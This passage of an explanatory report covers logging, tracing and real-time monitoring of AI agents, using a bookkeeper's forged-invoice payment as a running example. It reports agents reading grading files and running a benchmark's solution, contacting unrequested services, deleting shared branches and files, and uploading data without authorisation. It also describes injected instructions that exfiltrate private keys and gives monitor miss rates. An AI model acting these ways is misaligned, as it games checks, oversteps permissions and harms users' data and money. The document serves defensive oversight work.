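Her deployer is in the best position to run the tests. It has the scaffold, the system prompt and the list of connected tools, and it can detect a change and start a test automatically. Running her 30 tasks three times after each change would take 90 runs, which she would pay for directly or through her subscription. One participant in the NIST workshops said that companies have little incentive to build monitoring unless customers agree to pay for it. The deployer would also have to process her mail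 and payment records, though she could expose less private information by supplying invented or redacted invoices for the tests.

Tool providers could help by offering a practice mode. A payment company, for example, can simulate declined payments and changed bank details more realistically than the deployer can. But it sees only the calls to its own service, so it wouldn't notice if the agent paid by card on another company's website.

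Outside evaluators would be more independent. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that third parties often have access only to public data, and that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. They recommend that governments fund independent research and support researchers' access to company data. Such research could uncover failures shared by thousands of users, but a government-funded laboratory is unlikely to test one firm's month-end package.

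The most workable arrangement is probably for the deployer to run the tests and the user, or someone who knows the work, to supply the right answers. A small firm's outside accountant, for example, may already compare payments with invoices and could pass on any mistakes as new test cases.

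## What should a record of an agent's actions contain?

An activity log stores selected inputs, outputs and actions of an agent. It should let an investigator establish which agent acted, what it did, under which configuration, on whose instruction and with what effect. A chat history rarely covers all of this. For example, it may contain the message "Paid invoice 4417" but not the account number, the agent's instructions at the time or the name of the person who approved the payment.

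### How much to record, and for how long

Chan and colleagues describe logs at several levels of detail. A deployer might keep only summaries or samples of what an agent did, or it might record everything, which they suggest a regulator could require in a high-risk setting. Tool use, reasoning and memory could have separate logs for different readers. A log can also record changes to the agent itself. They give the example of an update to the model's weights, but for an agent that a user configures, changes to its memory and instructions will usually matter more. More detailed logs are more useful, but they are also more intrusive and more expensive to store and analyse.

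Both deployers and tool providers can keep logs. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to better show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the provider's log to better show the effects of the tool itself. The bookkeeper's payment provider, for instance, can record which account received the money but not the email that led the agent to choose that account.

Chan and colleagues argue for long retention because some harm appears late. Their example is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decisions and analyses how the new employees perform. Bias in its decisions might become visible only after years, and perhaps only in data from many companies. By then the user may have replaced the agent with another that has the same inputs and memory, so an investigator would need to combine the two agents' logs. Chan and colleagues don't propose a specific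 retention period. Even an ordinary payment dispute can begin after a short period has ended, since a supplier that gives customers 30 days to pay has no reason to complain before then.

### One payment, field by field

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent pays an invoice during its morning run. The deployer's log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry for the payment | What it helps establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
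| Time | 14 May 2026: requested 07:12:41, approved 07:58:20, completed 07:58:22 | The order of events |
| Session and step | Run 0514, step 31 | Which other steps belong to the same run |
| Agent and parent agent | Assistant 88; no parent | Which agent acted, and whether another agent gave it the task |
| Instructing person | The bookkeeper, through her weekday schedule | On whose instruction the agent acted |
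| Versions | Model 4.2; system prompt 19; her instructions 7; month-end package 3; payments tool 2.1 | The configuration at that moment |
| Tool and arguments | `make_payment`: paper supplier, account ending 0932, €1,250.00, invoice 4417 | What the agent tried to do |
| Approval | The bookkeeper; the request displayed the payee, the amount and the end of the account number | Who allowed it, and on what information |
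| Result | Accepted, reference P-5521 | What the payment provider reported back |

The version numbers are useful only if the deployer also keeps the old texts. If the bookkeeper is now on version 9 of her instructions and nobody has kept version 7, an investigator can tell that the instructions have changed but not what they were.

On 15 June the paper supplier writes that invoice 4417 is unpaid. The bookkeeper finds the entry and sends the reference to the payment provider, which confirms that the money went to the account ending 0932. So the tool did what the agent asked, but earlier payments to the same supplier went to an account ending 2206.

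She then searches the log for where the new account first appears. On 11 May, the agent opened an email saying that the supplier had changed banks, and in the next step it saved the new details to memory. On 14 May, it loaded those details shortly before requesting the payment. Version 7 of her instructions includes her old rule to use the most recent bank details a supplier has given. The email was forged, the agent followed her rule, and she approved the payment. The remedy is to change the rule so that someone confirms new bank details by phone.

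Other causes of the same loss would have left different evidence. If every email and note had contained the old account number but the payment arguments had contained the new one, the model would have made the mistake. If the arguments had been right but the provider had paid another account, the provider would have been at fault. A payment with no entry in the record would suggest that the agent had used an unrecorded route or that someone else had access to the account.

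The example also shows a weakness of recording only important actions, an option Chan and colleagues mention. Opening an email on 11 May didn't look important, and a log of payments alone would have left out the cause. A 30-day retention limit would also have deleted the records of the email and the payment before the supplier complained.

### Linking steps and sub-agents

A trace is a record of one run as a tree of operations. Each operation, called a span, has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. If the bookkeeper's agent starts a sub-agent to collect invoices from supplier websites, and the sub-agent downloads the wrong file, an investigator can follow the identifiers from the download to the sub-agent and then to the main agent's request. Chan and colleagues suggest that combined logs could also help researchers model how a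 malfunction spreads through a network of agents.

The tree has gaps if a service doesn't pass the identifiers on. A sub-agent on another company's server might then appear as one call with one answer, even if it took 50 steps.

A trace shows which operation started which, but not where a piece of information came from. The forged email and the payment belong to different runs on different days, so they appear in separate traces. To connect them, each memory note needs an identifier, and the log must record which step wrote the note and which steps later read it.

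### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the fields in these records, so that one tool can read traces from several agent products. The fields include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response.

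OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts, messages and tool definitions optional. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A deployer that keeps the defaults would probably not have the text of the forged email. OpenTelemetry also has no fields for agent calls that identify who gave the instruction or who approved an action. A deployer can add such fields, but other companies' software may not recognise them.

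The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, lists five versions with changes to the AI fields. One replaced the field for the AI system with a field for its provider, and another added conventions for MCP. Wang (*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. They remained in "Development" status, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells software that uses the conventions, but Wang warns against treating the field names as fixed.

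Software that already follows an old version of the OpenTelemetry conventions should keep using it unless its user switches to the newest one. As a result, two products that use OpenTelemetry can give the same detail different names. Anyone who keeps logs for years should store the version of the conventions with each record, or a later search may miss older entries.

Even with a common format, somebody has to make each agent produce the records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for each new framework. In November, the project was testing whether a team of AI agents could do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Some vendors now provide the records themselves. Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends traces from its API, managed agents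 and development kits to a customer's own monitoring tools, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). This helps companies that build agents on the platform more than it helps people who use a finished app.

Organisations can also record calls at a gateway, a program that their agents' requests pass through. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that logs each tool call with the identity used to make it and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". These logs supply some of the details missing from the common format, but only for calls that go through the gateway.

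### Recording from the operating system

A complete list of tool calls can leave out most of what an agent does on a computer. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction package for checking citations. Someone has added a line telling the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private keys, which can give access to other computers, and then does the expected check. The agent's trajectory contains one successful tool call, but the operating system's record shows a program opening a key and connecting to an unfamiliar website.

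In most agents the scaffold writes the trajectory, so the model can't simply misreport the arguments of a tool call. The record still has a gap, because the scaffold logs the command that starts a script but not what the script does afterwards.

AgentSpy runs an agent in a separate virtual machine and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It covers the agent and every program the agent starts, but leaves out very frequent calls that don't name a file, program or network address. It then summarises each run as a list of commands, files and websites, with a count for each. In one run, a single step in the trajectory looked up seven article titles, and the system record showed that this step connected to the same website 35 times.

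To compare two runs, AgentSpy first converts the counts to proportions. For each type of resource, the similarity of runs a and b is

similarity = Σ min(p_a, p_b) / Σ max(p_a, p_b),

where p_a and p_b are the shares of one resource in each run, and the sums cover all resources of that type. If one run makes 5/6 of its connections to one website and 1/6 to another, while a second run divides them equally, the similarity is (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2), or 0.5. Runs with the same proportions score 1 even if one makes ten times as many connections, so this measure wouldn't detect an agent that suddenly did much more of the same thing.

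Bühler and colleagues tested the method on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times in OpenAI's Codex. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included a very different task. The summaries therefore capture something about the task, although very different tasks should be fairly easy to tell apart.

They then looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers read the summaries and marked 16 combinations (18%) for activity unrelated to the task. In eight, the agent had contacted a service nobody had asked it to use. In six, it had read the files used to grade it. In 15 combinations (17%), the agent reached the result without using all the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of those it ran the benchmark's own solution instead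 of working out the answer.

These percentages measure what tests of the final result miss, not what trajectories leave out, and some of the marked activity was visible in the trajectory too. "Unrelated" also covers some fairly harmless behaviour, such as searching DuckDuckGo while checking citations. The researchers marked a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, and they sometimes consulted the trajectory to understand the agent's intent.

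The security test used one malicious script from each of five attack categories, and each task was run five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent used an older model known to follow such instructions often. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy's fixed rules flagged 14 of those (78%). In all four missed runs, the script added a malicious destination to a code project's settings, but the agent never sent anything there during the test, so it broke none of the rules.

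The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the actual rate could be as high as 9%, by the same calculation as for tests with no failures. Ordinary office work might also break the rules more often than these tasks did, because it involves more websites, and a user would have to add each legitimate one to a list of permitted sites.

The monitoring didn't slow the agent down by a statistically significant amount in any of 12 comparisons. But running times varied so much that comparing ten runs with monitoring to ten without could have detected only a large effect. The study also used a single scaffold, so results might differ for other agents.

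Sysdig, which sells a competing kind of monitoring, found that the operating system records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The announcement gives no sample size or method. The ratio is also weak evidence of danger, since one harmless command can start several small programs.

For the bookkeeper's wrong payment, the operating system's record would be less useful than the agent's own. It would show a connection to the payment provider, but not the account number or the reason for choosing it. It also covers only the computer it runs on. If her mail server secretly copies messages on its provider's machine, neither record will show it. The two records are most useful together, with a shared time and session identifier, because an investigator can then compare the action the agent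 requested with the programs that ran.

### Storage and sampling

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording everything can be impractical. In their example, a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories would have to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They give no storage figures, but a rough calculation shows that the storage needed depends heavily on how the log is designed.

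Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. Storing each piece of text once takes 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per token. But the scaffold sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. A log that stores the full input each time would contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

or about 20 megabytes. OpenTelemetry's optional field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model, so a deployer that turns it on for every call could end up with this repetition.

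| What the deployer stores | One run | One user, 250 runs a year | 100,000 users, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each piece of text once | 0.4 MB | 100 MB | 10 TB |
| The full input at every step | 20 MB | 5 GB | 500 TB |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a year of records would cost about $200 a month in the compact form and $10,000 in the repetitive one. Compression would narrow the difference, while browser screenshots could make both forms much larger. Storage costs are negligible for one small firm in either form. A large deployer would probably spend more on searching and analysing the records than on keeping them.

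Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more for high-stakes agents than for others, such as those that summarise meetings. They also point to network security, where companies came to record only a sample of traffic, for example one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens but badly for investigating one incident, because a log that keeps one run in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of omitting the run with the wrong payment. Sampling single steps is worse still, because it leaves out steps that connect the email to the payment.

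It also matters when the deployer decides whether to keep a run's full record. OpenTelemetry lists five details that software should provide at the start of an agent call for use in sampling: the type of operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port number. None of them indicates whether the run will end in a large payment. A deployer can instead hold the full record until the run ends, keep it if the run included a payment or an error, and keep a random sample of the rest. But the run on 11 May included neither, so the deployer should also keep a short entry for every tool call and memory change, even when it discards the full text.

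Snowflake says that teams often drop data to save money and then lack it when they need it most. This is plausible, but Snowflake sells storage for such records and gives no figures for how often this happens.

### Protecting the log from changes

An agent should not be able to edit or delete its own log. If the agent runs with the user's permissions and the log is an ordinary file on the user's computer, a mistaken cleanup can delete the log along with the data. The developer whose agent deleted 48,218 files also lost their stored history. A separate program should write the log to a place where the agent's credentials don't work.

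Fingerprints can reveal whether a log entry was changed after it was written. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone alters the entry for 14 May, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the most recent entries. The deployer can make such tampering detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The bookkeeper's accountant, for example, could keep these fingerprints without receiving any of her mail.

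This matters because a deployer may be partly responsible for the loss it is investigating. Fingerprints show only that nobody has changed an entry since the outsider received a copy. They don't show that the entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action.

System-level records need the same protection. AgentSpy collects its evidence inside the agent's virtual machine and copies it out after the run, so an agent that gained administrator rights could in principle tamper with the evidence before it is copied. Sysdig advertises its product's records as "immutable" and says a compromised agent can't alter them, but the announcement includes no independent test of either claim.

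### What logs cannot show

A log can show that the bookkeeper approved the payment after 46 minutes and that the end of the account number was on her screen, but not whether she compared it with the old number. It also doesn't reliably show why a model chose an action. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, and even readable reasoning may not include everything that led to the choice.

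Missing actions are also hard to find. If the agent never opens an urgent invoice, the log has no entry for it, so someone would have to compare the log with the mailbox to notice.

Many effects also occur outside the recorded systems. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data without authorisation to a public text-sharing site to get a web address it could cite. The agent's log could include the upload, but not who read the data afterwards. In the bookkeeper's case, "Accepted" means only that the payment provider took the request. An investigator would need the bank's records to find out who controls the account ending 0932 and whether any of the money is still there.

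## How can an agent's actions be checked while it is running?

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that software or a person can flag, pause or block them. The bookkeeper used the activity log to trace the wrong payment a month after the money had gone. A check on the morning of 14 May, between the agent's request and the payment, could have stopped the money from leaving the firm's account.

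A deployer can run several checks in a row, usually cheapest first. The table shows the information each check could have used when the agent asked to pay the paper supplier €1,250, using an account number from a forged email.

| Check | What it sees | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and limits | The tool's name, the arguments and running totals | A harmful payment that fits the rules | Someone has to write and update the rules |
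| Small classifier | The call, or a short stretch of text | Harm that depends on earlier events | A little computing, plus false alarms |
| Second model | The user's instructions and the agent's calls, and sometimes what the agent read | Whether the user really agreed; facts outside the transcript | More computing and some delay |
| Probe of the model's internal state | The model's internal activity as it prepares the call | Whether the information behind the call is true | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples |
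| Human approval | Whatever the request displays | Details the person doesn't check | Time and attention |

### Fixed rules and spending limits

The bookkeeper's €2,000 limit would have let this payment through. A rule that holds any payment to a new account number would have stopped it, because the supplier's earlier payments went to a different account. The rule works even if nobody knows the email is forged. It needs almost no computing and gives the same result every time, but it also holds the first payment to every new supplier and the first payment after a supplier genuinely changes banks.

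Rules in the payments tool don't cover other ways the agent could pay, such as using the card stored in the user's browser. They also work poorly for tools that accept free-form commands, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

Claude Code's auto mode therefore uses rules mainly to let safe calls through. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search files run without further checks, as do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review with version control. Switching on auto mode suspends any of the user's own rules known to allow arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to run Python, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the later checks. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

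### Cheap classifiers and two-stage checks

The best published cost figures come from classifiers that screen text. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' requests and Claude's answers to block jailbreaks, but they don't judge tool calls in general.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the original classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the 23.7% figure is an estimate based on how many tokens the classifiers would process, using 1,000 sampled pairs of requests and answers. It doesn't measure how long users had to wait.

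*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that cut the overhead to roughly 1% by checking in two stages. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. A larger classifier examines an exchange only if the probe's score passes a threshold, and the system then averages the two scores. Over a month of real traffic, this version refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

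The saving follows from a simple formula:

total overhead = cost of the cheap check + share flagged × cost of the expensive check.

Suppose a cheap check runs on all traffic and an expensive check runs only on the 3% that the cheap one flags. If the cheap check adds 0.5% to the computing bill and the expensive one would add 20% if it ran on everything, together they add 0.5% + 0.03 × 20%, or 1.1%. The expensive check never runs on the cases that the cheap one misses, so if the cheap check catches 90% of harmful cases, the whole system can't catch more than 90%.

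Srikumar and Nguyen argue from the fall in Anthropic's overhead that agent monitoring can become affordable. Checking in two stages should help with agents too, but the 1% figure may not apply to them. A classifier can often recognise a dangerous request from its wording, but a `make_payment` call looks much the same whether the invoice is real or forged, and a monitor may have to read a long history to tell the difference. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company and calls the computing cost significant, though OpenAI gives no percentage there. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

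### A second model that reads the context

In auto mode, calls that the rules don't clear go to a second model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its description of the mode. This model first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block the call if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

Auto mode is instructed to judge what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block that deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

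The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and the results because they might contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it. In tests on actions that went beyond what users wanted, the checker also did worse with the full transcript. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

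This checker would probably allow the bookkeeper's payment, because it would see her instruction to use the most recent bank details and a payment that appears to follow it, but not the forged email. A checker that also read the email might ask her to confirm the new account, but then any stranger who wrote to her could try to manipulate the checker too.

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

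| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

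An outside test apparently gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. This account is second-hand, and the scenarios deliberately made the permissions ambiguous, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. But they fit Anthropic's own finding that the checker's main weakness is judging consent. Some missed actions never reached the checker because the rules had already allowed them, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of unauthorised actions of the types that do reach it.

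### Probes of the model's internal state

A probe can also look for signs of a risky action before the model has written the tool call. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained two kinds of probe on the openly available models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. The probes use features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. People can label some of these features, such as one for passwords.

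The risk probe was right for 90.3% of tool calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The results for high-risk calls are more informative:

| Model | High-risk calls that the probe rated high | Other calls that the probe wrongly rated high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 of 69 (71%) | 20 of 918 (2.2%) |
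| Gemma 3 27B | 61 of 89 (69%) | 30 of 915 (3.3%) |

Simpler probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the version with separate features because an auditor can see which features led to a warning.

The risk labels came from groups of keywords and tool names, with sending email and running commands rated high and looking things up rated low. The probe therefore learned to predict the type of tool, not whether using it would be a mistake. A fixed rule could sort many calls the same way by reading the tool's name once the model had written the call. On unfamiliar tools, this probe and the simpler ones matched the labels in only 44% to 53% of cases. In one trading example, it rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up an order and viewing account details.

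The probe that predicts whether a tool is needed may be more useful, because it can detect when the agent fails to act. In replayed test tasks, GPT-OSS didn't call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those omissions. However, in the main test it also predicted a tool call at 23% of the steps that needed none.

Neither probe could detect that the bank details were forged, because the model's activations reflect the text it was given, whether or not that text is true. A small firm that uses a model through an API also can't normally access its activations, so the company running the model would have to provide the probe.

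### Asking a person

The bookkeeper could have caught the forgery by phoning her supplier, which none of the automated checks could do. But people often approve requests without examining them. Anthropic said in its description of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it gave a figure of 97% in a later announcement.

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

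The study has obvious limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people might be more careful with their own files or their employer's money. Anthropic also used the results to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is large and gives good reason to doubt that an approval button guarantees a real review. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

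### Why most alerts are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a deployer's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. If a person spent two minutes on each, the day's alerts would take 336 hours, or the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A second check that keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones would make the task manageable:

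| System | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Both checks, if their errors are independent | 86 | 100 | 46% | 6 hours |
| Both checks, if the second keeps 20% of the false alerts | 86 | 2,000 | 4% | 70 hours |

The last row shows why the checks should be independent. A second check might wrongly flag only 1% of all harmless actions, but it receives only the actions that the first check has already flagged. If both checks react to the same features, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

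Combining different kinds of check can reduce this problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers matched each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well. The tester study was less encouraging. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a human had approved. Both must therefore have stopped 137, and humans stopped only six that auto mode missed. People refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so having these testers review the commands auto mode let through would have added very little.

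If auto mode's measured error rates applied to the million actions, it would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 4,000. Human reviewers couldn't handle that many, but most of auto mode's blocks don't go to a human. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. In that case, a false alarm adds only one retry. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether an alert interrupts a person or only makes the agent try again.

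When people have to review alerts, they need to understand the work being monitored as well as the alerts themselves. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, and cite a figure that 71% experience burnout. They add that a reviewer at a bank may have to decide whether an agent's treatment of a customer was defensible or discriminatory, which requires more than sorting alerts quickly.

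### More scrutiny for riskier actions

Deployers can also reduce false alerts by checking the riskiest actions more closely. Suppose the deployer can identify a group of 10,000 actions, out of the million taken each day, that includes 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the monitor examines only that group, it gives 81 true alerts and 99 false ones without a second check. It misses the ten harmful actions outside the group, so the remaining actions still need simple rules or limits.

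Partnership on AI recommends basing the level of scrutiny on the stakes, the reversibility of the agent's actions and the agent's affordances. The stakes are high if, for example, an agent handles sensitive financial data or works in a regulated field. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to reverse. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools or keeping memory between sessions. More affordances make it harder to see how an error might spread from one step to another. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

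For the bookkeeper, this would mean little or no checking of mail searches, a quick check of replies to suppliers, and the strictest checks on payments to new accounts. Clicks on "submit" in her browser would also get closer checks than clicks on "back".

Harm can begin with a task that looks low-risk. Partnership on AI lists summarising content as a low-stakes task, but the Comet attack began with a request to summarise a web page, and the danger came from the agent's other tools. Opening the forged email on 11 May would also have seemed routine. A deployer should therefore rate the risk of the whole configuration, and rate it again when the user adds a tool. Otherwise the bookkeeper's agent might keep the light monitoring that was suitable when it could only draft letters.

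### How people supervise agents in practice

People monitor agents live less often than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. The developers set rules beforehand, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed its results, but they rarely watched it work. Those who looked at its actions or reasoning mostly skimmed them. Some took an unusually long run as a sign that something was wrong.

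Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers saw little need to watch their agents because they gave them small, quick tasks. The interviews were in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on longer jobs, so that explanation may no longer hold. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study shows how oversight works in some well-equipped teams, but not how common each habit is.

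The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They did this partly because they found code they hadn't written harder to judge, and because they had to review everything again after each correction.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at supervising agents over time, because they lose the necessary skill and attention when an agent does most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, hurried approvals could teach the agents to produce work that is easy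 to approve rather than correct.

The paper argues for this position from earlier research and presents no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that experienced users will fail to adapt.

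Mitchell and colleagues suggest some fairly practical remedies. A user can write down the expected answer before seeing the agent's. An agent can present a batch of related actions together rather than ask about each one. Employers can arrange breaks, rotate the work and have staff regularly do the task without AI. They can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's study did, or track whether people spend less time on each review without rejecting more. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees.

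The bookkeeper could look up the supplier's previous account number and write it down as the expected answer before opening the approval request. Better still, the request could show the old and new numbers side by side.

To check an agent during every kind of task, software would have to work out which decisions matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests this for programming. One part uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. A monitoring model receives the record up to that objection and must identify the decision that most needs the user's confirmation, citing one or two pieces of evidence.

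Given the original record, the eight models cited at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues then organised each record into groups that connected the user's demands with the agent's actions and responses, which raised every model's score, to between 37% and 61%. For three of the models, the average score on the original records fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third.

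Each of these sessions contained a decision worth raising, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would bother a user unnecessarily. The benchmark also can't include decisions that users should have questioned but never noticed. Even so, a user who saw only what these monitors selected would often miss the decision that mattered.

For another part of AgentMonBench, the researchers made five changes to each of 100 programs. Each change contradicted the program's documentation but passed all its existing tests. The models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for explaining these changes from the original material. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed its instructions, and an automated monitor may also fail to notice when it didn't.

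### Pausing and undoing

A monitor can prevent harm only if it finishes its check before the action takes effect. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs a slower safety model alongside its products instead of making users wait for it. That is reasonable for text or for a file edit that the user can reverse, but a payment may go through before the check finishes. The deployer can hold payments until the check is done while other work continues. The bookkeeper could also have the agent queue its payments at 7 a.m. and send them at noon. The delay would matter little because few invoices are due within hours.

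Repeated refusals can be a reason to stop the whole run. In auto mode, the agent stops and brings in the user after three refused actions in a row or 20 in one session. If it has no way to ask the user, the program ends instead. Stopping is safer than continuing, but it might leave most of a scheduled run's work undone.

Stopping halfway can also create new errors. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, it might pay again when it restarts. To prevent this, the scaffold should record each completed step, and the payment provider can refuse a second payment with the same invoice reference. Correcting the agent and letting it continue may not work well either. Two of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found this inefficient and unreliable, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

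Undoing an action usually requires preparation. For example, someone has to save a copy of a file before the agent changes it, and keep the copy where the agent can't delete it. PocketOS's recent backups were stored where an agent could delete them. Some actions can't be fully undone. The bookkeeper can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read the first one.

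Undoing an agent's actions also becomes less useful the longer they go undetected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal, and OpenAI learned of it only in August, one to three months later. No user had configured that agent, so the incident is weak evidence of how quickly a deployer would notice a problem in a customer's agent. But after such a delay, a 30-day backup would be useless, and nobody can undo a disclosure once other people have read the information.

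### Should deployers limit agents instead of monitoring them?

Limits have an advantage over monitoring because an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. If Claude Code had had read-only access to the developer's original files, no monitor would have needed to recognise its faulty script within 103 seconds. Limits also produce no alerts for anyone to review.

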